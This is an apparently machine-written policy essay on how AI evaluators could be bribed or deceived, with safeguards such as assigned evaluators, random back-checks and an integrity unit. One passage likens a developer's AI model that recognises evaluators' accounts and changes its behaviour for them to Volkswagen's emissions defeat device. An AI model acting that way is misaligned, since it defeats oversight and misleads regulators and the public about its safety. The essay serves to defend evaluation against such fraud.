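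Governing the pace of AI might also require someone to check how developers use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run and disclose how much of that computing goes to making models more capable. They warn that using these logs to verify a slowdown would create strong pressure to cheat, and that their basic method could not withstand it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra safeguards. The most obvious way to cheat is to defraud the evaluator, for instance by labelling research as work for customers.

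One part of Amodei's plan would lower the stakes. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A favourable report would then give a company less legal protection than it may in Connecticut. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, which would be hard to reconcile with the draft that Politico published.

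### Why outright bribery may stay rare

There is a good case that none of this will produce much crime, because developers can get most of what they want legally. They can release a model before the report is ready, limit what the evaluator sees, or publicise only the tests that went well. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written before any jurisdiction made release depend on test results, argues that developers even benefit from some alarming findings, because a frightening ability is also impressive. They can promote such findings by choosing what access to grant and which results to feature.

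Suppose a clean result is worth $76 million to a developer, and lawful choices about timing, scope and wording would bring it $60 million of that. A bribe could then add only $16 million, which in the earlier example would be too little to justify bribery even if the chance of detection were just 1%. Truong and colleagues also proved that no fixed, published test can reliably make developers improve abilities it doesn't cover. A developer that can raise its score by training for the test has little reason to bribe someone for a better one.

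The record so far also fits this argument. Meta's 27 private variants, OpenAI's hidden funding of FrontierMath and the limits on Apollo's access each helped a developer or protected it from scrutiny, and nobody has shown that any of them broke the law. The argument is probably right for the largest developers.

It works less well for everyone else. A bettor, a contractor with access to secret test questions or a manager chasing a bonus usually has no lawful way to make the same gain. A start-up that would fail an honest audit can't fix the problem with careful wording.

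Reform could also weaken the argument for large developers. Secret questions prevent them from training for the test, and a law guaranteeing access and prompt publication prevents them from hiding or delaying bad results. If such rules cut the lawful gain in the example from $60 million to $10 million, a bribe could add $66 million and would be profitable if the chance of detection were below about 3.7%. Developers might then switch to unlawful methods, much as Indonesian village officials changed their methods when audits became certain. The rules would still be worth having, but the risk of bribery would be highest just after they took effect, before anyone had learned to detect it.

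### Warning signs and tests of the forecast

Several patterns would justify a closer look, although each can have an innocent explanation:

- A certifier charges less than the work should cost and fails almost nobody.
- Scores bunch just above a pass mark, but not on similar tests where nothing is at stake.
- A model does much better or worse in a government test than the released version does in public ones.
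- A developer changes evaluators soon after a critical draft.
- Evaluators often join the developers they have just assessed, especially after favourable reports.
- More reports end without a conclusion, or appear just after a launch or share sale.
- New accounts bet heavily, or trading in a developer's shares jumps, shortly before a report.

There is perhaps a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a court or regulator will have found that someone sold or obtained false certificates for AI products. There is about a 50% chance that by then an evaluator will have said publicly that a developer cut its access because of a finding, and perhaps a 30% chance of a proven case of someone rigging an AI result to win a bet. A proven cash bribe from one of the largest developers to an outside evaluator seems much less likely, at around 5%. These are rough judgments, because the formula can't be used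 to calculate them unless the real chance of detection is known.

If that cash bribe comes to light before any false certificate does, the forecast will have been wrong about both the offender and the method. It would also be wrong if the Illinois audits went ahead and independent repeats of a random sample found very few false results, since developers there will choose their own auditors and the verdicts will matter. A few years without a scandal would be much weaker evidence against the forecast, because the pollution audits in Gujarat looked respectable until engineers repeated the measurements.

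## Which safeguards would protect AI evaluators?

Two measures would probably protect AI evaluators best: having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, and repeating a random sample of evaluations. The first removes the developer's easiest way to reward or punish an evaluator. The second raises the chance of being caught, which deters a large company far more than having to pay a larger bribe. Most other measures are weaker, but several are cheap and need no new law or institution.

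### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can promise next year's contract for a lenient report and withhold it after a harsh one. In the earlier example, the threat of losing a contract cut the lowest bribe an evaluator would accept from $830,000 to about $280,000. If a third party assigns the work, the developer can no longer make that threat or promise repeat business, a form of bribe that is very hard to prove. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for assignment, though it tested assignment together with fixed fees, back-checks and bonuses.

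The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, with money from an opt-in industry fee. The best objection to assignment is that evaluators aren't interchangeable. Only a few can test whether a model works against the people overseeing it, and assignment by lottery might send a team that specialises in biological weapons instead. But a draw among even three or four qualified teams would make a developer's promise of future work nearly worthless, because the developer couldn't keep it. The opt-in fee is a weakness because, if developers can avoid assigned audits by not paying, those that expect a bad result won't pay.

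Someone also has to pay the assigned evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. It estimates the contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, $10 million would pay for nearly 50 assessments of that size, so the fund would run out of qualified people long before money.

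If developers paid into a common fund, they would no longer pay evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, provide the first money and that an independent nonprofit run the fund. A few large contributors could still influence the total by threatening to leave if the evaluators became too strict. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Congress created one in 2002 for the board that inspects US auditors, and most of the board's money comes from fees that listed companies must pay.

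Back-checks raise the chance of detection directly. Suppose a second team repeats a random fifth of all evaluations and catches 70% of the false results among them. Each false result then faces an additional, independent 14% chance of exposure, which would raise the overall chance of detection in the earlier example from 10% to about 23%. The company would need to gain about $490 million for a bribe to pay, up from $188 million, and the trader's threshold would rise from $3.2 million to about $6 million. If each repeat costs as much as the original, back-checks add 20% to the total cost of evaluation.

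A back-check can show that a result is wrong, but it doesn't show whether anyone took money. It also works poorly for an embedded evaluator's interviews because nobody can repeat them. A second team would have to review the notes and transcripts instead. Government institutes could check one another's ordinary test scores. NAAIMES (2026), the ten-member network that ran the joint tests described earlier, aims to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. Its members could repeat a sample of each other's tests, though they would struggle to share classified ones.

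Bonuses can help or do harm, depending on what they reward. Paying a tester for each fault found makes it more expensive to bribe the tester to stay silent, because the bribe has to match the bonus. But it also gives the tester a reason to want faults. The economist Luciano Andreozzi made a similar point in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (2004), using a game in which an inspector first decides how often to inspect and others then decide whether to break the rules.

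Suppose a developer saves $1 million by skipping a safety measure and loses $4 million if the tester finds out. The developer will comply if the tester checks more than 25% of the time. Each check costs the tester $50,000, and the tester earns a $200,000 bonus for each fault it finds. If it checks 26% of the time, the developer complies, so the tester finds nothing and loses $13,000 on average. At 24%, the developer skips the measure, every check finds a fault, and the tester makes $36,000 on average. The tester therefore earns the most by checking slightly too rarely to deter the developer, and a bigger bonus strengthens that incentive.

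A tester on such a bonus might also invent faults. The Gujarat bonus largely avoided these problems by rewarding auditors whose readings matched the back-checks, so an invented fault would count against an auditor too. But an evaluator rewarded this way may leave out something unusual, expecting the second team to miss it. This method is safer for numerical scores than for judgments.

### Experts with ties to developers

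Disclosure is one of the easiest rules about conflicts of interest to adopt but, on its own, one of the weakest. It makes colleagues and journalists more likely to notice a conflict, but leaves the conflict in place. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that it can even backfire. They had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. AI evaluators should still disclose their ties, but someone without those ties should make the disputed judgments.

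Limiting evaluators' shareholdings removes a motive to go easy on a developer that exists even when nobody offers a bribe. An evaluator with $2 million of a developer's shares loses $100,000 if a harsh report lowers the price by 5%. A blind trust wouldn't help, since the evaluator would know what went into it. Selling the shares is the simplest remedy, but Koivula and Tlaie note that people who have worked for AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Until they can, they shouldn't evaluate the company whose shares they hold.

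Cooling-off periods make a job less useful as a bribe. Suppose a job at the developer is worth $1.2 million more to an evaluator than the next best one. If the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance of getting it soon after the report, the prospect is worth $960,000. If a two-year wait cuts that chance to 40%, the prospect is worth $480,000. The evaluator in the earlier example, who had a 1% chance of being caught, wanted at least $530,000, so the wait would be just enough to make the bribe too small. But honest evaluators would also have to give up well-paid jobs for two years, and some will decide not to become evaluators.

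The main objection to all these rules is that few experts lack ties to developers. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff, but they warn that people who share friends and ideas tend to overlook the same things. Excluding everyone with a tie would leave too few evaluators, but the existing evaluators would be hard to trust if their ties were ignored.

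Two American heart associations let a panelist with a tie to a company that competes in the relevant market join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). A former OpenAI engineer could similarly explain OpenAI's systems to an evaluation team without deciding whether they are safe. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend independent proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. Such tests could let accident investigators and accountants prove their skill without first working for a developer.

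A betting ban would place almost no burden on honest evaluators. It should cover shares and event contracts linked to any developer, and it should apply to the people who write questions and edit reports as well as those who sign the reports. Anonymous accounts will make some bets hard to trace, but when investigators find a bet, they can punish it without proving that the bettor changed a result.

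### Access, publication and lawsuits

Guaranteed access gives developers less to threaten evaluators with. A developer that has already promised an evaluator access to its next three models can't punish a harsh report by withholding the next one. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

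Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for disputes over access. Before testing begins, the evaluator records the question, the version of the system and the evidence it needs. A developer that objects to a request must offer an alternative, and if the two can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If evidence is still missing, the evaluator can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion.

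That last option protects the public only if an inconclusive report has consequences. If officials treat it like a clean report, a developer can get most of what a bribe would buy by restricting access, as Apollo's complaint about OpenAI's pilot suggests. Treating it like a bad report gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but an unscrupulous evaluator could then demand endless documents and withhold a clean result, so the arbitrator has to protect developers as well.

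METR's experience shows how much publication rights vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. But even an unused veto can make an evaluator write more cautiously, and METR expects future work to have different terms. In its report on four developers earlier in 2026, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where it said so. In November, it had to report that, for Anthropic, redacted information had been important. Every evaluator could easily include such a statement so that readers would know how far to trust the published evidence.

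The open letter would allow redactions only within a limited time and only to protect certain interests, including intellectual property, security and public safety. Those categories are so broad that Anthropic's redactions of the November assessment might well have qualified. Kalkar and colleagues add a better check, in which an oversight body would receive the full report and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Someone outside the company could then tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing fact.

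Developers' best objection is that each extra copy of their secrets gives thieves another target. The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near misses. An oversight body could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive passages on the developer's premises.

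Evaluators also need protection from lawsuits over honest work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer then offered outside researchers comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged their work. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a discussion draft in Congress would give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would limit lawsuits by victims as well as by developers. The families of those who died at Brumadinho would have had a much harder case if they had needed to prove that the auditors acted wilfully. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who followed established best practices, which seems fairer.

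Whistleblower rewards raise the chance of detection. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases they help bring. On a $50 million penalty, the minimum reward would be $5 million, about six times the $830,000 bribe in the earlier example. Such rewards can encourage false reports, so an authority should pay only after it has proved a case. Koivula and Tlaie would also create a protected channel for reporting interference and punish companies that retaliate.

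### Secret questions and the right model

Splitting secret questions among several people limits the damage if an insider sells them. If one editor holds all 5,000 questions in the earlier benchmark example, a single leak could do up to 33% of the maximum harm. If 20 people each hold 250, that limit falls to about 2%. A developer could try to buy all 20 sets, but with a 10% chance of detection per deal, it would have an 88% chance of being caught. Splitting the questions also lowers their quality, because fewer people see each one and notice its mistakes.

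The evaluator should draw the questions at random after the developer has handed over the final model. Before the test, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The code reveals nothing useful about the questions, but an auditor can later use it to confirm that nobody replaced them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US standards institute has started a programme to evaluate models on blind datasets.

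Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send each question there and the developer may be able to record it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of access have concentrated on developers' secrets and neglected evaluators' privacy, and that without this privacy it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or results. Running the test on computers that neither side controls would help, but developers are reluctant to let valuable models leave their premises. If a developer refuses, the evaluator should assume it has seen the questions and should not reuse them.

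To guard against fraud, evaluators need proof that the system they tested is the one customers get. A fingerprint of the model's files can show whether two copies are identical, but an outsider usually can't see which copy answers customers. The developer may also change the instructions or filters around an unchanged model. Evaluators can run a simpler check by asking similar questions again after launch through ordinary customer accounts. With 500 questions each time, a fall in the score from 60% to 50% would be more than three times the usual sampling error.

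Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows why evaluators should test a model a second time, through accounts the developer can't connect with them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official laboratory tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could likewise try to recognise an evaluator's account and change how the model behaves for it. A second test of this kind can't cover models that the developer keeps inside the company.

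### Punishing only one side of a bribe

In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser at India's finance ministry, proposed that the law punish only the official for "harassment bribes", which officials demand for something a person is already entitled to, such as a tax refund. The payer would get the money back after a conviction, and the official would face a heavier penalty. Payers would then have a reason to report, and officials who expected this would be less likely to demand a bribe.

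Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues tested Basu's rule, which gives immunity to the person who pays a bribe, in an experiment reported in *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014). Immunity could substantially reduce corruption, but it worked less well when payers had little to gain from reporting or when officials could retaliate. In AI evaluation, the rule would suit a developer whose evaluator threatens to invent a bad result unless the developer pays. Retaliation would also be a problem if the same evaluator were going to test the developer's next model.

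The same rule would be dangerous when a developer bribes an evaluator for a result it doesn't deserve. In the earlier example, the company had to gain $188 million for the bribe to be worthwhile, almost entirely because exposure would cost it $500 million. If immunity removed that loss, the company would need to gain only about $3.3 million, even if the law doubled the evaluator's fine. In reality it would still lose customers and reputation, but the deterrent would be much weaker.

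A 2016 experiment by Engel, Goerg and Yu supports the same conclusion. Students in Bonn and Shanghai played bribers and officials, and officials were less likely to grant the briber's request when both sides faced equal punishment than when the briber faced a lighter one. A briber with little to fear can threaten to report an official who takes the money and does nothing, so leniency toward bribers can help enforce a corrupt deal.

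It would be better to give immunity to whichever side first reports a bought result, as competition authorities do with cartels and as Holden and Rodenberg propose for match-fixing. If the offer of immunity raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the company would need to gain $723 million for the bribe to be worthwhile. The false result should be void whichever side reports it, so that a developer can't use it and then confess.

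### What the current proposals leave open

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote many of the rules readers are supposed to judge them by. That is normal in a new profession, but it makes outside criticism more important.

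Bak-Coleman identifies five gaps in AEF-1. First, the checklist asks whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left last month or is discussing a job can truthfully answer no. Many medical journals ask about the previous few years. Second, AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding. The other three gaps concern family and friends, the hope of future access, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

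A question about simultaneous employment can miss an evaluator's past jobs and current job talks with a developer. METR's assessment of Anthropic recorded no simultaneous employment, though it disclosed elsewhere that one team member had been in job talks with the company. Bak-Coleman also found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on METR's report on four developers, including OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show this. Adding questions about jobs in the past two years and current job talks would reveal both cases.

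After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. His second essay, published on December 3, responds to that suggestion, and the team behind the standard doesn't appear to have answered it publicly yet. In their September letter, they already went further than AEF-1 on some points, such as protection from retaliation, and said that evaluators need far more than the standard provides. Hope of future access is the hardest problem to solve with a checklist, because almost every evaluator would have to say they have it. Only guaranteed access or independent assignment would remove the problem.

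The four Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues address a different weakness, fraud against the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for advanced AI in general. They say the leading developers should soon reach the second, at which auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. An evaluator who can check more for itself is harder to deceive. But a high level also makes readers trust the report more, so bribing a corrupt evaluator buys more influence. The levels therefore need to be combined with the group's other proposals, including standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation.

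The Decoder reports that AVERI, the institute leading this work, raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, says these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but employees often own shares in their company, so their donations raise a concern similar to Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors.

| Proposal | Main protection | What it changes in the model | Main gap |
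|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators disclose conflicts, and developers can't control them | Slightly raises the chance of detection | Past jobs, job talks and future access |
| Assurance Levels | Evaluators verify more for themselves | Makes fraud on the evaluator harder | The top two levels aren't yet feasible |
| Verification organisations (Kalkar and colleagues) | Binding arbitration and an overseer who sees the full report | Reduces the harm from refusing | Several new institutions, and a law to create them |
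| Pooled fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund chooses and pays evaluators | Removes future contracts as a reward or threat | Developers could stop contributing |

None of these proposals includes an investigator who looks for bribery, so they would work best alongside a body that does.

### An integrity unit for AI evaluation

The unit's rules should bind everyone who can change a result or learn it early, including evaluators' staff and contractors, leaderboard operators, and the developer's employees who prepare models and files for testing. They should also bind managers who can reward or punish an evaluator. The rules would still apply for two years after someone leaves, as they do for tennis players who stop competing without formally retiring. Contracts could bind most of these people, and accreditation would depend on signing them. The police and regulators would still deal with outside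 gamblers.

Covered persons would have to report any corrupt approach or threat within three working days. They would also register job talks with a developer they had evaluated in the past year or expected to evaluate in the next. Registering a talk would not be an admission of wrongdoing. A single case could not give the unit a reason to examine job offers, but a pattern could, for example if evaluators who wrote favourable reports got offers three times as often as their colleagues.

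To find leaked questions, the unit would compare each model's scores on public questions, secret questions already in use, and fresh questions that nobody has used. A model that does better on public questions than on secret ones may have trained on the public set, which is gaming but may not break any rule. A higher score on secret questions than on fresh ones would suggest a leak, for example if a model answered 70% of the secret questions correctly and 58% of equally difficult fresh ones, while its rivals did equally well on both. With 400 questions in each set, such a gap would rarely occur by chance.

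Evaluators would also deposit a time-stamped copy of each draft before the developer saw it. The unit could then examine a random sample of later changes and the developer's comments. Many changes would be innocent, since developers correct mistakes. But if reports on one developer became milder after review three times as often as reports on others, the pattern should be investigated.

To check for bets, the unit would give exchanges a list of covered persons and ask them to look for matching accounts. It should send the dates of sensitive reports only after publication, because sending them earlier would leak valuable information. Anonymous platforms couldn't match names, so the unit would need help from data firms that trace linked accounts.

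As with betting alerts in sport, most of the unit's alerts would probably be false alarms, because most evaluations are honest. The unit should therefore treat alerts as reasons to ask questions, and keep them confidential until it has other evidence.

Investigators would need the power to demand phones, bank records and drafts from people covered by the rules. An evaluator's phone may contain a developer's secrets or a whistleblower's name, so a separate reviewer should remove anything unrelated to the case before investigators see it. People under suspension should keep their pay and get free legal help, which would avoid one of the harsher features of tennis's anti-corruption system. An outside panel would decide serious cases on a balance of probabilities, with a right of appeal.

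Bans would deter individual evaluators but not large developers. In the earlier example, deterring a company that could gain $1 billion from a changed result would take a loss of about $2.7 billion if the chance of detection were 10%, or about $700 million if it were 30%. A private unit couldn't impose such fines, so it should void the corrupt result, publish its findings and refer the case to regulators. It should also order repeats of the evaluator's other recent work, because one bribe casts doubt on all of it.

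A unit with 15 staff might cost $6 million a year, well under half the tennis agency's budget. If five developers each paid $20 million into a compulsory version of the pooled fund, the unit would use 6% of the money. The best host would be the nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, with a budget fixed for several years at a time. The unit shouldn't belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members it would investigate, or to the Frontier Model Forum. The Commerce Department is also a poor choice because it tests models itself.

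### Who could corrupt the integrity unit

Investigators would be vulnerable to the same job offers as evaluators. A developer under investigation could hire someone from the unit to learn what the investigators knew, as KPMG did when it hired an inspector from the audit board. The unit's staff should therefore also be covered persons, with a longer cooling-off period and a ban on discussing jobs with any developer while they have access to its case. Two people should have to agree before the unit closes a case, and an outside reviewer should reopen a random sample of closed cases each year.

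Governments could use the unit against a developer they disliked, or tell it to leave a favoured one alone. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies, which is a good reason to keep the unit outside the executive branch. The unit's directors should serve one fixed term, unlike the tennis agency's hearing officers, who depend on its supervisory board for another term.

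Evaluators could also misuse the unit by reporting rivals, and one of its employees could sell news of an investigation to a trader. A small unit can never rule this out, but it can make leaks easier to trace by limiting each file to the few people who need it and recording who opens it.

Nobody has proved that anyone bribed an AI evaluator, and a unit with no cases may start treating minor breaches as serious ones to justify its budget. A sensible start would be three people who keep the registers, receive reports and commission back-checks. They would need outside lawyers and investigators only when a case arose.

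### Which measures should come first

Within weeks, evaluators could ban betting, keep a register of job discussions and include a statement about redactions in every report. Soon afterwards, buyers could start repeating the tests behind certificates, beginning with certifiers that charge very little and fail almost nobody. Certificates are the most likely target for bribery, and a standard test is much easier to repeat than an embedded evaluator's work. Meanwhile, developers could let evaluators retest released models through ordinary accounts.

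Independent assignment and a compulsory levy would take longer because they need legislation. The start of the Illinois audits in 2028 is a natural deadline for passing it. If developers begin choosing their own auditors then, they and the firms they hire will have a reason to defend that arrangement, so it will be harder to change later.

The three-person unit could start before then and publish how many approaches, job talks and failed back-checks it records. If covered persons reported only one or two approaches in the first two years and repeat tests found few false results, the unit could stay small. A steady flow of either would justify the full version, with investigators and powers to demand evidence.
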